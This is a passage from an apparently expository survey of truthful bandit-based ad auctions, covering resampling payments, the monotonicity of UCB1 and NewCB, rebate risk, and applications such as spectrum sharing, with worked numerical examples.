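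An honest advertiser profits in fewer than 5% of sales, those in which the auctioneer lowers its bid and the ad still gets the click. Once the advertiser knows the auctioneer's random choices, it always wishes it had bid something else. If its bid stayed at 2, a bid of 1 would have won the same click for half the price. If the auctioneer lowered its bid, a higher bid would have brought a larger rebate. The mechanism is therefore not universally truthful, so the T^(2/3) limit of 2009 does not apply to it.

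The advertiser also has to trust the auctioneer to randomize as announced. An auctioneer who announced r = 0.1 but never lowered a bid would collect the full bid for every click, and no advertiser could prove the cheating from a single sale.

### Truthful for every click table

The proof treats the allocation rule as a fixed function from bids to clicks. A bandit rule is such a function once the click table is fixed, even though the auctioneer sees only part of the table. If the rule is monotone for that table, honest bidding is best on average over the coin flips. If the rule is monotone for every table, this holds for every table, so the mechanism is ex-post truthful.

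A weaker kind of monotonicity gives a weaker kind of truthfulness. If a higher bid brings more clicks only on average over users' behaviour, the proof applies to the average click curve, and the mechanism is stochastically truthful. By the same reasoning, if a rule is monotone on average over a prior on the other advertisers' bids, honest bidding is best on average over that prior. Determining which learning rules are monotone in the stricter sense is a separate problem.

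An honest advertiser never loses money, whatever the clicks and the coin flips, because it bids what a click is worth to it and pays at most that bid per click. If the rule is monotone for every click table, then for every table the auctioneer never pays an advertiser on average over the coin flips. In a particular sale, however, it may have to pay advertiser i up to b_i · C_i · (1/r − 1), which is large when r is small.

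### How much welfare is lost

The auctioneer keeps all n bids with probability (1 − r)^n, which is at least 1 − nr, and the outcome is then the same as under the original rule. Otherwise, a change in the outcome can lower welfare by at most b_max, the highest possible value of a click, in each of the T rounds. Average welfare therefore falls by at most r · n · T · b_max for every click table. With r = 1/T, the loss is at most n · b_max, which does not grow with T.

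Babaioff and colleagues also prove a bound that doesn't depend on the number of bidders, for rules that come close to the best possible welfare. If a rule always achieves the best possible welfare, the mechanism achieves at least a fraction

1 − r/(2 − r)

of it on average. If the rule guarantees only some fraction of the best possible welfare, the mechanism guarantees that fraction times 1 − r/(2 − r). At r = 0.1 the loss is at most 5.3%, whether there are two bidders or two thousand.

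The fraction is the average of the factor χ. A bid is unchanged with probability 1 − r, and a lowered bid is on average (1−r)/(2−r) of the original, so the overall average is 1 − r/(2−r). The outcome that is best for the true values therefore keeps, on average, 1 − r/(2−r) of its welfare when the modified bids replace those values. The rule maximizes welfare under the modified bids, so its outcome does at least as well by that measure. Its actual welfare is at least as high, since no modified bid exceeds the true value.

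The argument also works for any learning rule whose regret is at most R for all bids and click-through rates. The mechanism's regret is then at most R plus r/(2−r) times the value of always showing the best ad. With r = 1/T, the extra loss is about half the value of one click.

The bound compares the mechanism with the best possible outcome, and it need not hold relative to the original rule's welfare. In the worked example, the rule's welfare is 2 and the mechanism's average welfare is 1.893, a ratio of 0.9464, which is below 1 − r/(2−r) = 0.9474. The bound does not cover this rule because the rule wastes the click whenever the bid is below 1.

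Wilkens and Sivan give a more extreme case, in which a rule serves n bidders only if every bid meets its threshold, and every bid is exactly at its threshold. Lowering any one bid then reduces welfare to zero, so the mechanism keeps only a fraction (1 − r)^n of the welfare. With ten bidders and r = 0.1, this is about 35%.

### When the rule could run again

Babaioff and colleagues also apply the method where rerunning the rule is possible but takes a lot of computation. Their main example is a network in which each link has an owner with a private cost, and a buyer wants the cheapest path between two points. The standard truthful payments require a new search for each link on the path, while the one-run method needs a single search.

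The bidders are now sellers, so the payment formula integrates over all higher costs, up to infinity, and no uniform draw covers an infinite range. Babaioff and colleagues use a more general estimate: draw a point from any distribution that covers the range, and divide the height of the curve at that point by the probability density there. They raise an owner's reported cost by dividing it by the square root of the factor that would have lowered a bid. Without the square root, the average modified cost would be infinite. For r below 1/2, the average length of the chosen path is at most 1 + r/(1 − 2r) times the shortest, or about 1.01 times at r = 0.01.

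The same choice between methods arises in machine learning. *Welfare-Optimal Classification with Accuracy Auctions* (Sadi, Saig and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies users who bid for correct predictions from a classifier, such as a medical diagnosis. The algorithm weights each user's example by the bid, so each run of the rule means training the classifier again. Finding a user's exact price takes a search with many trainings. The estimate of Archer and colleagues takes one extra training per user who might have to pay, and resampling takes one training in total. Sadi and colleagues list resampling as truthful without qualification, but it is truthful only on average over the coin flips. Their main experiments use the exact search, which is practical there because few users need it.

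A mechanism that can compute the probability of an outcome at other bids doesn't have to change the outcome. *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* (2026) describes a mechanism that assigns jobs to machines with private costs. It keeps the original assignment and uses the computed probability at a different report to draw a random bonus with the right mean. A bandit auctioneer cannot do this, because the outcome at another bid depends on how users would have reacted to other ads.

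### The rule whose payment could not be computed

In the two-round auction that illustrated the informational obstacle, the bids are 3 and 2, and both users would click ad 1. Advertiser 1 should pay 2 or 4, depending on whether the first user would have clicked ad 2, but the auctioneer never showed ad 2 to that user.

The rule is monotone for every click table, so resampling applies. Let r = 0.1, and suppose for simplicity that advertiser 2's bid stays at 2. Advertiser 1's payment then depends on the fate of its bid of 3:

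| Advertiser 1's modified bid | Probability | Payment if the first user would not click ad 2 | Payment if the first user would click ad 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| stays at 3 | 0.900 | 6 | 6 |
| falls, but stays above 2 | 0.031 | −54 | −54 |
| falls below 2 | 0.069 | −27 | 0 |
| average | | 1.87 | 3.75 |

When the bid stays at 3, the auctioneer sees the same clicks in both cases, so it must charge 6 in both. The average payments differ because of the 7% of sales in which the modified bid falls below 2. Ad 2 then gets round 1, and the auctioneer sees whether the user clicks it. If the user doesn't, ad 1 gets a click in round 2 and its advertiser receives 27. Otherwise ad 1 gets no clicks and no money changes hands. The average payments are close to the original payments of 2 and 4, and the gap narrows as r shrinks. At r = 0.01 the averages are 1.99 and 3.98.

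The false bids that beat honest bidding at the compromise price of 3 no longer do so. If the first user would not click ad 2 and a click is worth 2.50 to advertiser 1, the advertiser can still get one free click by bidding below 2, but now earns 2.95 on average by bidding honestly. If the first user would click ad 2 and a click is worth 1.80, advertiser 1 earns nothing by bidding honestly and loses 0.36 on average by bidding just above 2.

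## Learning rules that reward higher bids, 2010

Resampling turns any monotone allocation rule into a truthful mechanism, so the remaining task was to find a monotone rule that learns quickly. In 2010 Babaioff and colleagues showed that UCB1 is monotone on average over clicks and designed a rule, NewCB, that is monotone for every click table.

### From algorithm to allocation rule

When each click on ad i counts as a reward of b_i / b_max, UCB1 shows the ad with the highest value of

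(b_i / b_max) · (clicks on ad i / m) + √(2 log T / m),

where m is the number of times ad i has appeared. The regret bounds for UCB1 hold for any rewards between 0 and 1, so they carry over.

In this version an ad with a tiny bid gets the same bonus as any other. Over a million rounds, UCB1 shows an ad with a bid of 0.01 about 110 times, even if the best ad is worth 0.50 per showing. Babaioff and colleagues also describe multiplying the whole score, bonus included, by the bid. The low bidder's score is then about 0.05 after one showing without a click, and the ad does not appear again.

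In both versions, a higher bid raises the ad's score. This does not prove that a higher bid brings more clicks, because one extra showing early in the sale changes which rivals appear afterwards and what the auctioneer learns about them.

### Why UCB1 is monotone on average

The proof has to compare two sales that diverge after a few rounds, so Babaioff and colleagues re-index the clicks. In effect, each ad has a stack of face-down cards marked "click" or "no click", and each showing of the ad turns over its next card. The result of a showing then depends on how many times the ad has appeared before, rather than on the round, as in the ordinary click table.

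If clicks are independent coin flips with constant rates, the next card is a fresh coin flip in any round, so the two descriptions give every possible sale the same probability. A rule that is monotone for every set of stacks is therefore monotone on average over clicks. With stacks, an ad shown more often gets at least as many clicks, because the extra showings turn over more cards from the same stack. So it is enough to prove that a higher bid never reduces the number of showings.

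The proof works for any deterministic algorithm that meets three conditions:

- The choice of ad depends only on how often each ad has appeared and how much reward it has earned.
- If an ad would get the round, it would still get it with a higher total reward from the same number of showings.
- A change in one ad's record cannot move the round from one of the other ads to another.

UCB1 meets them because it computes each ad's score from that ad's own record. This requires the bonus to use log T, as above. The original algorithm uses log t, where t is the current round. With log t, extra showings of ad 1 would increase the bonuses of ads 2 and 3, and the one shown fewer times would gain more, so it might overtake the other.

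Suppose two sales have the same stacks and the same rival bids, but advertiser 1 bids low in one and high in the other. When ad 1 does not get a round, the third condition implies that the rivals' records alone determine which rival does. These records are identical at the start, so the first rival shown is the same in both sales and turns over the same card. The records then still match, so the next rival is also the same, and so on. The higher bid can delay the rivals' rounds but cannot change their order.

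The rest is an induction over rounds. Suppose that ad 1 has so far been shown at least as often in the high-bid sale as in the low-bid sale. If it has been shown more often, one more round cannot put it behind. If it has been shown equally often, the rivals have reached the same point in their sequence, and all the records match except that ad 1's clicks count for more in the high-bid sale. By the second condition, if ad 1 gets the next round in the low-bid sale, it also gets it in the high-bid sale. Ad 1 therefore never falls behind.

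Combining UCB1 with resampling at r = 1/T gives a stochastically truthful mechanism. Its regret is of order √(nT log T) in the worst case and of order (n/δ) log T when the best ad leads by δ.

In 2009 Babaioff and colleagues had already found a stochastically truthful mechanism with nearly the same regret as UCB1, but its prices make it impractical. With a small probability, the auctioneer shows random ads for the whole sale, and it charges advertisers only when this happens. For fixed bids, the average payment needed for truthfulness is a polynomial in the click-through rates, and the auctioneer can collect it term by term.

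In the two-round auction that illustrated the informational obstacle, with bids of 3 and 2, advertiser 1 should pay 2μ_1 + 2μ_1μ_2 on average. When the auctioneer shows random ads, a click on ad 1 followed by a click on ad 2 has probability μ_1μ_2/4, so the auctioneer can collect the second term by charging for this event. If the auctioneer shows random ads in one sale out of ten, it must charge 36 for a click on ad 1 in round 1, and another 72 if a click on ad 2 follows. Advertiser 1 may therefore owe 108 for one click worth 3 to it. In longer sales, the charge can reach b_i · (4n)^T. With resampling, an honest advertiser never pays more than a click is worth to it.

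### How a lower bid can win a better round

UCB1 is not ex-post monotone. Babaioff and colleagues illustrate this with two ads and two rounds. Neither ad would get a click in round 1, but either would in round 2. If the algorithm shows the higher bidder's ad in round 1 and the other ad in round 2, the lower bidder gets the only click, so an advertiser does better by bidding low.

UCB1 as written above shows every new ad once, so the first two rounds don't depend on bids. The same problem appears two rounds later. Let T = 4 and b_max = 1, and suppose advertiser 2 bids 0.5. The users in rounds 1, 2 and 4 would click either ad, and the user in round 3 would click neither.

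| Round | Would the user click? | Ad shown if advertiser 1 bids 0.8 | Ad shown if advertiser 1 bids 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | ad 1 | ad 1 |
| 2 | yes | ad 2 | ad 2 |
| 3 | no | ad 1 | ad 2 |
| 4 | yes | ad 2 | ad 1 |
| Clicks on ad 1 | | 1 | 2 |

After round 2 both ads have one showing and one click, so the ad with the higher bid is shown in round 3. Its bonus then falls from 1.67 to 1.18, and the other ad is shown in round 4.

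With resampling at a very small r, advertiser 1 pays 0 on average if it bids 0.3 and receives 0.5 on average if it bids 0.8. If a click is worth 0.8 to it, it earns 1.30 by bidding honestly and 1.60 by bidding 0.3. Babaioff and colleagues state that, with UCB1, the auctioneer never pays an advertiser on average over the auctioneer's coin flips, whatever the click table. The 0.5 that advertiser 1 receives contradicts this claim, which holds only if the average is also taken over clicks.

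This problem cannot arise with stacks, because ad 1's second showing would have the same result in round 3 as in round 4. An advertiser can therefore profit from losing early rounds only if it knows something about when users click. For example, if users click more in the evening than in the morning, an advertiser may prefer to lose the morning rounds to a rival.

### NewCB

Babaioff and colleagues designed NewCB to be monotone for every click table. It works by elimination, and at the start all ads are active.

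1. The rounds rotate through the ads, so that every n-th round is ad i's designated round. If ad i is still active, the auctioneer shows it there.
2. If the designated ad is no longer active, the round goes to the active ad with the lowest number. The auctioneer ignores the click in such a round when it updates its records.
3. For each active ad, the auctioneer keeps a lower bound L_i and an upper bound U_i on b_i μ_i, the ad's value per showing. They start at 0 and b_i, with bids scaled so that b_max = 1. After each designated showing, the auctioneer computes the interval b_i · (c_i/m_i ± √(8 log T / m_i)), where c_i and m_i count clicks and showings in designated rounds only. The new bounds are the overlap of this interval with the old one. If the two do not overlap, both bounds move to the midpoint of the old interval and stay there.
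4. After every round, the auctioneer permanently removes each ad whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound of any active ad.

Gonen and Pavlov's auction also eliminated ads, but after each removal the remaining ads moved up in the rotation to fill the gap. Suppose three ads rotate in the order 1, 2, 3, and a higher bid by advertiser 3 removes ad 1 after round 3. Ad 2 then gets round 4, ad 3 gets round 5, and ad 2 gets round 6, which ad 3 would have had without the higher bid. If only the user in round 6 would click, advertiser 3 has lost a click by bidding more. Under NewCB, ad 3 keeps round 6, and ad 2 takes over ad 1's rounds.

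Designated rounds also keep an active ad's click record independent of the bids, because the ad appears in all of its designated rounds whatever anyone bids. Changing an advertiser's bid therefore only multiplies the ad's bounds by a constant. If the auctioneer also counted clicks from rounds left vacant by removed ads, an ad's record would depend on when its rivals dropped out, and so on the bids. If removed ads could return, their records would have gaps that depend on the bids.

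The bounds may only tighten, so that removing one ad early cannot keep another in the sale. Suppose the auctioneer used only the latest interval, and a higher bid by advertiser 3 removes ad 2 in round 50. With the lower bid, ad 2 stays, has a lucky streak, and in round 100 its lower bound is high enough to remove ad 1. The higher bid would then keep ad 1 in the sale, where it could take vacant rounds from ad 3. If bounds only tighten, ad 2's lower bound can never rise above its upper bound from round 50. That upper bound was already too low for ad 2 to stay in the high-bid sale, so any ad that ad 2 could later remove is already gone there.

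The full proof compares two sales with the same click table, with advertiser i bidding low in one and high in the other. The bar is the highest lower bound of any active ad.

- Within each sale, the bar never falls. The ad that sets it cannot fall below it unless another ad raises the bar further.
- In every round, the bar is at least as high in the high-bid sale. If the ad that sets the bar in the low-bid sale is also active in the high-bid sale, its lower bound there is at least as high. If it is not, the bar in the high-bid sale has already passed its upper bound.
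- Every rival that is active in the high-bid sale is therefore also active in the low-bid sale, where it has the same upper bound and faces a bar that is no higher.
- If ad i is active in the low-bid sale, it is active in the high-bid sale. Ad i cannot remove itself. A rival that sets the bar in the high-bid sale is also active in the low-bid sale, with the same lower bound, and ad i stays above that bound there with a smaller upper bound.

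The published proof multiplies some of these comparisons by the ratio of advertiser i's two bids. This is correct for ad i's own bounds but not for its rivals' bounds, because their bids have not changed. The argument works without the factor.

Ad i therefore never loses a round by bidding more. It keeps its designated rounds for at least as long. If it gets a vacant round with the low bid, the designated ad is also out when ad i bids high, and ad i still has the lowest number among a smaller set of rivals. So NewCB is pointwise monotone, which is stronger than the ex-post monotonicity that resampling requires.

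### How fast NewCB learns

With near certainty, the bounds L_i and U_i contain the true value b_i μ_i for every ad in every round. When they do, the best ad stays active because its upper bound is at least its true value, and no other ad's lower bound can exceed that value.

After t rounds, every active ad has had about t/n designated showings. Its bounds are then at most 2√(8n log T / t) apart. An ad whose value is more than twice this distance below the best ad's is already out, so the loss in round t is at most about

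4 · √(8n log T / t).

The total regret over all rounds is of order √(nT log T). If the best ad leads the second best by δ, the rule eliminates every other ad after order (n log T)/δ² rounds, and the regret up to that point is of order (n/δ) log T. UCB1 has the same rates.

The earlier comparison of the two-phase mechanism with UCB1 used two ads, one worth half as much as the other. In that example, with a million rounds, NewCB removes the weaker ad after about 4,000 showings if the click counts stay close to their averages. It loses about 1,000 in click value, compared with about 3,800 for the two-phase mechanism and at most about 440 for UCB1. With a billion rounds, NewCB loses only about 1,500.

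With resampling at r = 1/T, NewCB gives an ex-post truthful mechanism with these regret rates. The truthfulness guarantee holds for any clicks, but the regret bounds assume constant click rates. If an ad becomes popular only after NewCB has removed it, the auctioneer will never find out. Advertisers should still bid honestly in that case, but the mechanism may lose a large share of the possible welfare.

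### Randomized against deterministic mechanisms

NewCB led Babaioff and colleagues to a theorem that separates deterministic from randomized mechanisms under identical conditions. The theorem considers two advertisers and a mechanism that does not know in advance how high the bids can be. The mechanism must be ex-post truthful and normalized, though both properties may hold only on average over coin flips. If its regret is at most of order b_max T^γ, ignoring logarithmic factors, then γ must be at least 2/3 for a deterministic mechanism but can be 1/2 for a randomized one.

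The lower bound is the version of the 2009 result that does not assume scale-freeness. For the randomized mechanism, NewCB has to work without a known b_max, so the auctioneer divides all bids by the highest bid received. When the lower bidder bids more, its scaled bid rises and the other stays at 1. When the higher bidder bids more, its scaled bid stays at 1 and its rival's falls. The rival then gains no rounds, and with only two ads, any round it loses goes to the higher bidder. With three ads, a round might pass between the two lower bidders, so this step does not automatically extend.

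Randomization rarely helps an auctioneer maximize welfare, because the VCG auction is deterministic, truthful and achieves the highest possible welfare. Randomization can help only when something prevents the auctioneer from using VCG. In a case Dobzinski and Dughmi found in 2009, the obstacle was the amount of communication between bidders and auctioneer, but Babaioff and colleagues consider that auction rather unnatural because it must sell either all items or none. In the bandit auction, the obstacle is a lack of information.

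NewCB is deterministic, so an auctioneer who could see the whole click table could make it truthful without randomization. It is not exploration-separated, because the bids can eliminate an ad and so give another ad a round in which the first ad's click could have decided whether it survived.

NewCB also violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, so it does not settle the 2009 question of whether a fast-learning rule can satisfy that condition and be pointwise monotone. With three ads, a higher bid by advertiser 3 can remove ad 1, and ad 1's rounds then go to ad 2, a transfer between two rivals that the condition forbids.

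The 2010 mechanisms based on UCB1 and NewCB are both randomized, and each has regret of order √T (up to a logarithmic factor) in the worst case and log T when the lead is fixed. Padmanabhan and colleagues later summarized the 2010 results instead as √T for mechanisms that are truthful on average over clicks and log T for randomized ones.

### Later monotone rules

Thompson sampling, another popular bandit algorithm, keeps a probability distribution for each ad's click rate. In each round it draws a random rate from each distribution and shows the ad with the highest draw. The auctioneer can include bids by multiplying each draw by the ad's bid. The proof for UCB1 covers only deterministic algorithms, but it adapts to Thompson sampling with two ads if the random draws are matched to the number of times each ad has been shown. With three or more ads, the step about the rivals' order fails,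 because advertiser 1's bid can change the order in which the rivals appear. When ad 1's score is high, a rival can beat it only with an unusually high draw, which favours rivals that have been shown less often and whose click rates are therefore less certain.

*Thompson Sampling Based Mechanisms for Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (Ghalme, Jain and colleagues, 2017) studies the same problem as the crowdsourcing auction CrowdUCB, in which a buyer repeatedly hires one of several workers and gains M from each success. In every round the workers submit new bids, and the buyer draws a quality θ_i for each worker and gives the job to the one with the highest M · θ_i − b_i. Once the buyer has made the draws, a worker cannot lose the current job by asking for less. The expected number of jobs that go to any inferior worker grows only like log T.

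In the stronger of Ghalme and colleagues' two mechanisms, a truthful bid is best for the worker within each round, whatever the history, the random draws and the other bids. The weaker one guarantees this only with a probability that approaches 1. They acknowledge that a worker who can foresee later rounds may gain by losing a job now, as in the UCB1 example. They assume that workers who dislike risk and don't know how many jobs remain will consider only the current one, an assumption also made for CrowdUCB. In return, payments vary much less than under resampling.

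Researchers have designed monotone rules for other settings one at a time. Babaioff and colleagues report that Shnayder and colleagues designed one for a network router and combined it with resampling. For auctions with information about each user, researchers have also designed rules that eliminate ads.

A separate question is whether a deterministic mechanism can match UCB1 if it only has to be truthful on average over clicks. UCB1 is deterministic and stochastically monotone, so a suitable average payment exists. The auctioneer would have to compute a payment from the observed clicks that has the right average for every possible set of click-through rates.

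For the two-round auction with bids of 3 and 2, no such payment exists. The auctioneer shows only ad 1, so the average of any payment based on the observed clicks can depend only on μ_1, but the required average, 2μ_1 + 2μ_1μ_2, also depends on μ_2. This argument does not apply directly to UCB1, which shows every ad at least once, but UCB1 may show a weak ad too rarely to reveal what would have happened if that ad had appeared more often. In 2013 Babaioff and colleagues listed the question as open for every allocation rule with optimal regret, and no later paper appears to have answered it.

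## What resampling costs, 2009–2012

Resampling can make UCB1 and NewCB truthful with almost no loss of welfare, provided that r, the probability of lowering a bid, is tiny. But the smaller r is, the larger the rebates become. An advertiser whose bid the auctioneer has lowered receives

b · C · (1/r − 1),

where b is its original bid and C is its number of clicks. The regret theorems of Babaioff and colleagues set r = 1/T. In a sale of a million rounds, an advertiser who bids 1 and gets 1,000 clicks normally pays 1,000. With probability one in a million the auctioneer lowers the bid, and if the ad still gets its 1,000 clicks, the advertiser receives 999,999,000. If no click is worth more than 1, all the clicks in the sale together are worth at most a million.

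### Revenue that hangs on rare events

Suppose the only rival bids 0.5, so the ad gets its 1,000 clicks at any bid above 0.5 and practically none below. Myerson's payment is then 500. Under resampling, the advertiser pays 1,000 in nearly every sale. A lowered bid stays above 0.5 about half the time, so the advertiser receives a billion about once in two million sales. The average payment equals Myerson's, but an auctioneer who runs a thousand such sales will almost certainly collect 1,000 in each.

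Babaioff and colleagues acknowledge that revenue can be very low or negative in a sale with a rebate, but reply that an auctioneer who runs many independent auctions can average out the risk. In this example that takes a great many auctions, because the payment from one sale averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 707,000. The standard deviation of the total grows only with the square root of the number of sales, so it equals the expected total after two million sales and falls to 10% of it after 200 million.

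The auctions also have to be independent, and an auctioneer cannot achieve this by cutting one long sale into short ones. Either the auctioneer has to relearn the click rates in each short sale, or the click records carry over and a bid in one sale affects the next.

An auctioneer with limited funds may be unable to pay a rebate. If it can pay at most ten million, the average rebate in the example drops from 500 to 5, and the advertiser pays 995 on average for clicks that should cost 500. Wilkens and Sivan chose not to measure risk by what happens in, say, 99.9% of sales because ignoring rare events can drastically change the average payment.

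### What a cautious advertiser does

An honest advertiser never loses money under resampling, but at r = 1/T it almost never makes a profit. In the example, if a click is worth 1 to the advertiser, an honest bidder pays 1,000 for 1,000 clicks in all but one sale in a million. By bidding 0.6, it would pay 600 for the same clicks and make a profit of 400 in almost every sale.

The two bids have almost the same average profit, about 500, because the higher bid earns larger rebates. The truthful bid's average is higher by less than 0.0001. An advertiser who is even slightly risk-averse, or who doubts that the auctioneer would pay a billion, will therefore prefer the lower bid if it expects to win with it. For such advertisers the mechanism is an auction in which the winner pays its own bid, so the auctioneer can't take the bids as true values.

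### Choosing r

A larger r makes the rebates smaller and more frequent, but it also makes the auctioneer show the wrong ad more often. The table uses the earlier example of two ads that users click half the time, with clicks worth 1 and 0.50, in a sale of a million rounds. The last column gives how many sales it takes for the standard deviation of the first advertiser's total payment to fall to 10% of its average.

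| r | Largest payout, as a multiple of the clicks' value | Average welfare lost by lowering bids | Sales needed to average out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 999,999 | 0.1 | 200 million |
| 0.001 | 999 | 125 | 200,000 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1,250 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 12,700 | 2,200 |

These welfare losses add to the learning rule's own loss, which is about 1,000 for NewCB. The choice r = 1/T is smaller than the worst-case regret rate requires. With r = 1/√T, which is 0.001 here, resampling adds at most about √T/2 to the regret, and the largest payout is a thousand times smaller than with r = 1/T. But the auctioneer then loses the logarithmic regret rate for sales with a clear leader, which requires r to be at most of order (log T)/T.

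The two-phase mechanism of 2009 loses about 3,800 in this example and never pays an advertiser. Resampled NewCB loses less only if r is below about 2.2%, and at 2.2% its largest payout is 44 times the value of the clicks.

### The charges of 2009

Huge payments also occur in the earlier construction of Babaioff and colleagues, which charges advertisers only in occasional sales with random ads. The average truthful payment is a polynomial in the click-through rates, and the construction collects it term by term. A complete record of a sale lists the ad shown in each round and whether the user clicked. Under a deterministic rule, the probability of any given record is either zero or a product of T factors, each μ_j or 1 − μ_j. An ad's average number of clicks is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the ad's clicks in that record, so it is a polynomial too. Myerson's formula derives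 the average payment from it by integrating over lower bids, which changes only the coefficients.

To collect a term with k factors, the auctioneer charges for a particular series of k clicked showings. In a sale with random ads, the probability of this series is the term divided by n^k. The auctioneer therefore multiplies the coefficient by n^k and divides by the probability of holding such a sale.

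A term can have T factors, so the multiplier can reach n^T and the whole charge can reach b_i · (4n)^T. With two ads, the charge can be about a billion times the bid after ten rounds, whereas resampling with r = 1/10 pays out at most nine times the value of the clicks.

### Could another method have smaller rebates?

Wilkens and Sivan answered this question for methods that, like resampling, run the rule once and must work for every bounded monotone rule. They divide an advertiser's payment by the value of its clicks at its own bid, and measure risk by either the variance of this ratio or its largest possible absolute value. Under resampling, the ratio is 1 when the bid is unchanged and 1 − 1/r when it is lowered. The ratio has mean zero and variance 1/r − 1, which is also the largest payout.

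Wilkens and Sivan measured how well a method preserves the original outcome by the probability that all bids stay unchanged, or by the smallest share of the original rule's welfare or revenue that the method keeps, across all rules and bids. Resampling each of n advertisers' bids with probability r scores (1 − r)^n on each measure. They proved that when this score is above 1/e, or about 0.37, no other method that scores at least as high has a smaller variance or a smaller maximum payout. With ten advertisers, r must be below 9.5% for the theorem to apply.

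Two extreme rules show why the payouts must be so large, even with one advertiser. Suppose a method lowers the bid b with probability r.

- Under the first rule, the ad gets clicks only at bids of b or more. A lowered bid brings nothing, so the auctioneer has to collect the truthful price, b per click, whenever the bid is unchanged.
- Under the second rule, the ad gets the same clicks at every bid, so the truthful price is zero. The method looks only at the bids and the clicks, so it still charges b per click when the bid is unchanged. In the other cases it has to pay back, on average, (1 − r)/r = 1/r − 1 times the value of the clicks.

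Resampling pays exactly this amount every time. A method that sometimes pays less must at other times pay more.

With several advertisers, Wilkens and Sivan define π(M) as the probability that exactly the advertisers in a group M keep their bids. They prove that the largest payout multiple for an advertiser i outside M is at least π(M with i) / π(M). Suppose a rival method keeps all these ratios at or below 1/r − 1 and leaves all bids unchanged at least as often as resampling does. Starting with all advertisers and removing them one at a time shows that each of the rival's π(M) is at least as large as under resampling. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they must be identical.

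### Better terms for a particular rule

The theorem concerns methods that use no knowledge of the rule. Babaioff and colleagues point out that a method may have a better trade-off for some rules, and that the best mechanism may not come from converting a good bandit algorithm. The two-phase mechanism, for example, needs no rebates because the auctioneer can compute its payments exactly.

The two-round auction with bids of 3 and 2, where both users would click ad 1, also allows an improvement. Ad 1 gets both rounds at every bid above 2, so only the outcome at lower bids is hidden. The auctioneer can keep advertiser 1's bid with probability 0.93 and charge 2 per click, or treat it as zero with probability 0.07 and pay the advertiser 2 × 0.93 / 0.07 ≈ 27 per click. Advertiser 1's average payment is 1.86 if the first user would not click ad 2 and 3.72 if that user would, and the mechanism is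 truthful in both cases.

Resampling at r = 0.1 puts ad 1 behind its rival as often as the tailored method does, but it sometimes pays out 54. If the first user would not click ad 2, the standard deviation of the payment is about 13 under resampling and 8 under the tailored method. In an ordinary sale, an honest advertiser whose clicks are worth 3 makes a profit of 2 under the tailored method and nothing under resampling. It is unclear how far the tailored method extends to learning rules such as NewCB, whose click curve has many steps, each of which hidden clicks can affect.

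Babaioff and colleagues conjecture that resampling achieves the best possible trade-off for bandit auctions. They also ask how much welfare a mechanism must lose if it may never pay an advertiser. Both questions were still open in the 2015 version of their paper. The 2009 mechanisms that never pay an advertiser have regret of order T^(2/3), up to logarithms, and no bandit algorithm can do better than order √T, even with honest bids, so the answer to the second question lies between these two rates.

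### If the rule could run twice

The large rebates disappear if the auctioneer can run the rule a second time. Ilya Segal's method leaves every bid unchanged in the first run and calculates the refund from the second. The largest payout is then n − 1 times the value of the clicks, or nine times with ten advertisers, and the method loses no welfare.

In a bandit auction, a second run of a million rounds needs another million visitors, who would see ads chosen using a lowered bid. Because these visitors are different people from the first million, the refund would be right only on average over clicks. The auctioneer could reduce the welfare loss by holding the second run after only a fraction r of sales, but it would then have to divide the refund by r, which would bring back the large rebates.

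### Selling spare mobile data

*Truthful Prioritization Schemes for Spectrum Sharing* (Shnayder, Hoon and colleagues, 2012) applied resampling to a market in which phone owners sell surplus data to people nearby. The seller's phone acts as a router. Each buyer bids an amount per packet, and the phone forwards the highest bidder's packets first. The phone cannot observe how much a buyer would have sent with a different priority.

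An older pricing scheme by Varian and Mackie-Mason charges each forwarded packet the value of the best packet it displaced. Suppose the phone can forward one packet per second. One buyer values each packet at 3 and sends one every second, while another has a single packet worth 2 and resubmits it until it is forwarded. The first buyer then pays 2 every second for delaying the same packet. By bidding below 2, it can let that packet through once and pay nothing afterwards. Under resampling, the first buyer's average total payment is about 2, the value of the one packet it keeps out.

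Shnayder and colleagues simulated the market with r = 0.2. Welfare was almost the same as under the older scheme with honest bids, and much higher than with a fixed price when the connection was congested. Revenue varied widely, even though the largest payout at r = 0.2 is only four times the value of the packets. It ranged from −10,000 to almost 45,000 in the simulation's units across 200 sellers with a few different capacities and levels of demand.

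Rebates also give the seller a reason to cheat. If a central server lowers the bids, the seller can't skip that step, but it can still withhold service from buyers who are due a rebate, as Shnayder, Parkes and colleagues (2014) note in the extended version. Hiding the bids and telling the seller only the buyers' ranking does not prevent this, because a buyer ranked last is more likely to have had its bid lowered. With two equal bids and r = 0.2, the last-ranked buyer's bid has been lowered 36% of the time, and the seller loses an average of 0.8 times the original bid on each packet it forwards for that buyer. An ad auctioneer with r = 1/T has a far stronger motive to cheat, since in a sale of a million rounds it loses about a million times the original bid on each click on an ad whose bid was lowered.

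Shnayder and colleagues pool revenue across sellers. The server collects the buyers' payments and credits each seller with the lowered bid for every packet, so a seller earns most by forwarding the packets with the highest lowered bids. This leaves the server short of money, so it splits the sellers into two random halves and taxes each half to cover the other's shortfall. In the simulation, pooled revenue varied by less than 10,000, and sellers in similar settings earned similar amounts. The tax could exceed a seller's whole revenue, but the probability falls exponentially with the number of sellers.

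Pooling works with 200 sellers because rebates at r = 0.2 are common and moderate. At r = 1/T, a single rebate could exceed everything the pool collects.

Shnayder and colleagues also tested how often buyers should submit new bids. A buyer who valued packets at 5 competed with one who valued them at 4 and whose demand changed every ten seconds. When bidding periods were short, the first buyer gained by bidding 0.75 too low, because this kept it from overpaying while the rival's demand was high. With longer periods, up to 225 seconds, honest bidding did better. An auctioneer who holds many short auctions to average out the rebates may therefore give bidders a new reason to misreport their values.

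## Several ads per advertiser, 2013

A shoe shop may have one ad for boots and another for sandals, and a click on the boots ad may be worth more to the shop. In *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins let each advertiser have several ads, each with its own private value per click. Each advertiser submits one bid per ad before the first round, and in each round the auctioneer shows one ad or leaves the slot empty.

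When every advertiser has one ad, NewCB with resampling is truthful for every click table and learns about as fast as any bandit algorithm. But when advertisers have several ads each, a mechanism that is truthful for every click table can hardly use the bids.

### Two ads and one round

Suppose one advertiser has two ads, the sale lasts one round, and the auctioneer shows the ad with the higher bid. The user would click ad 1 but not ad 2.

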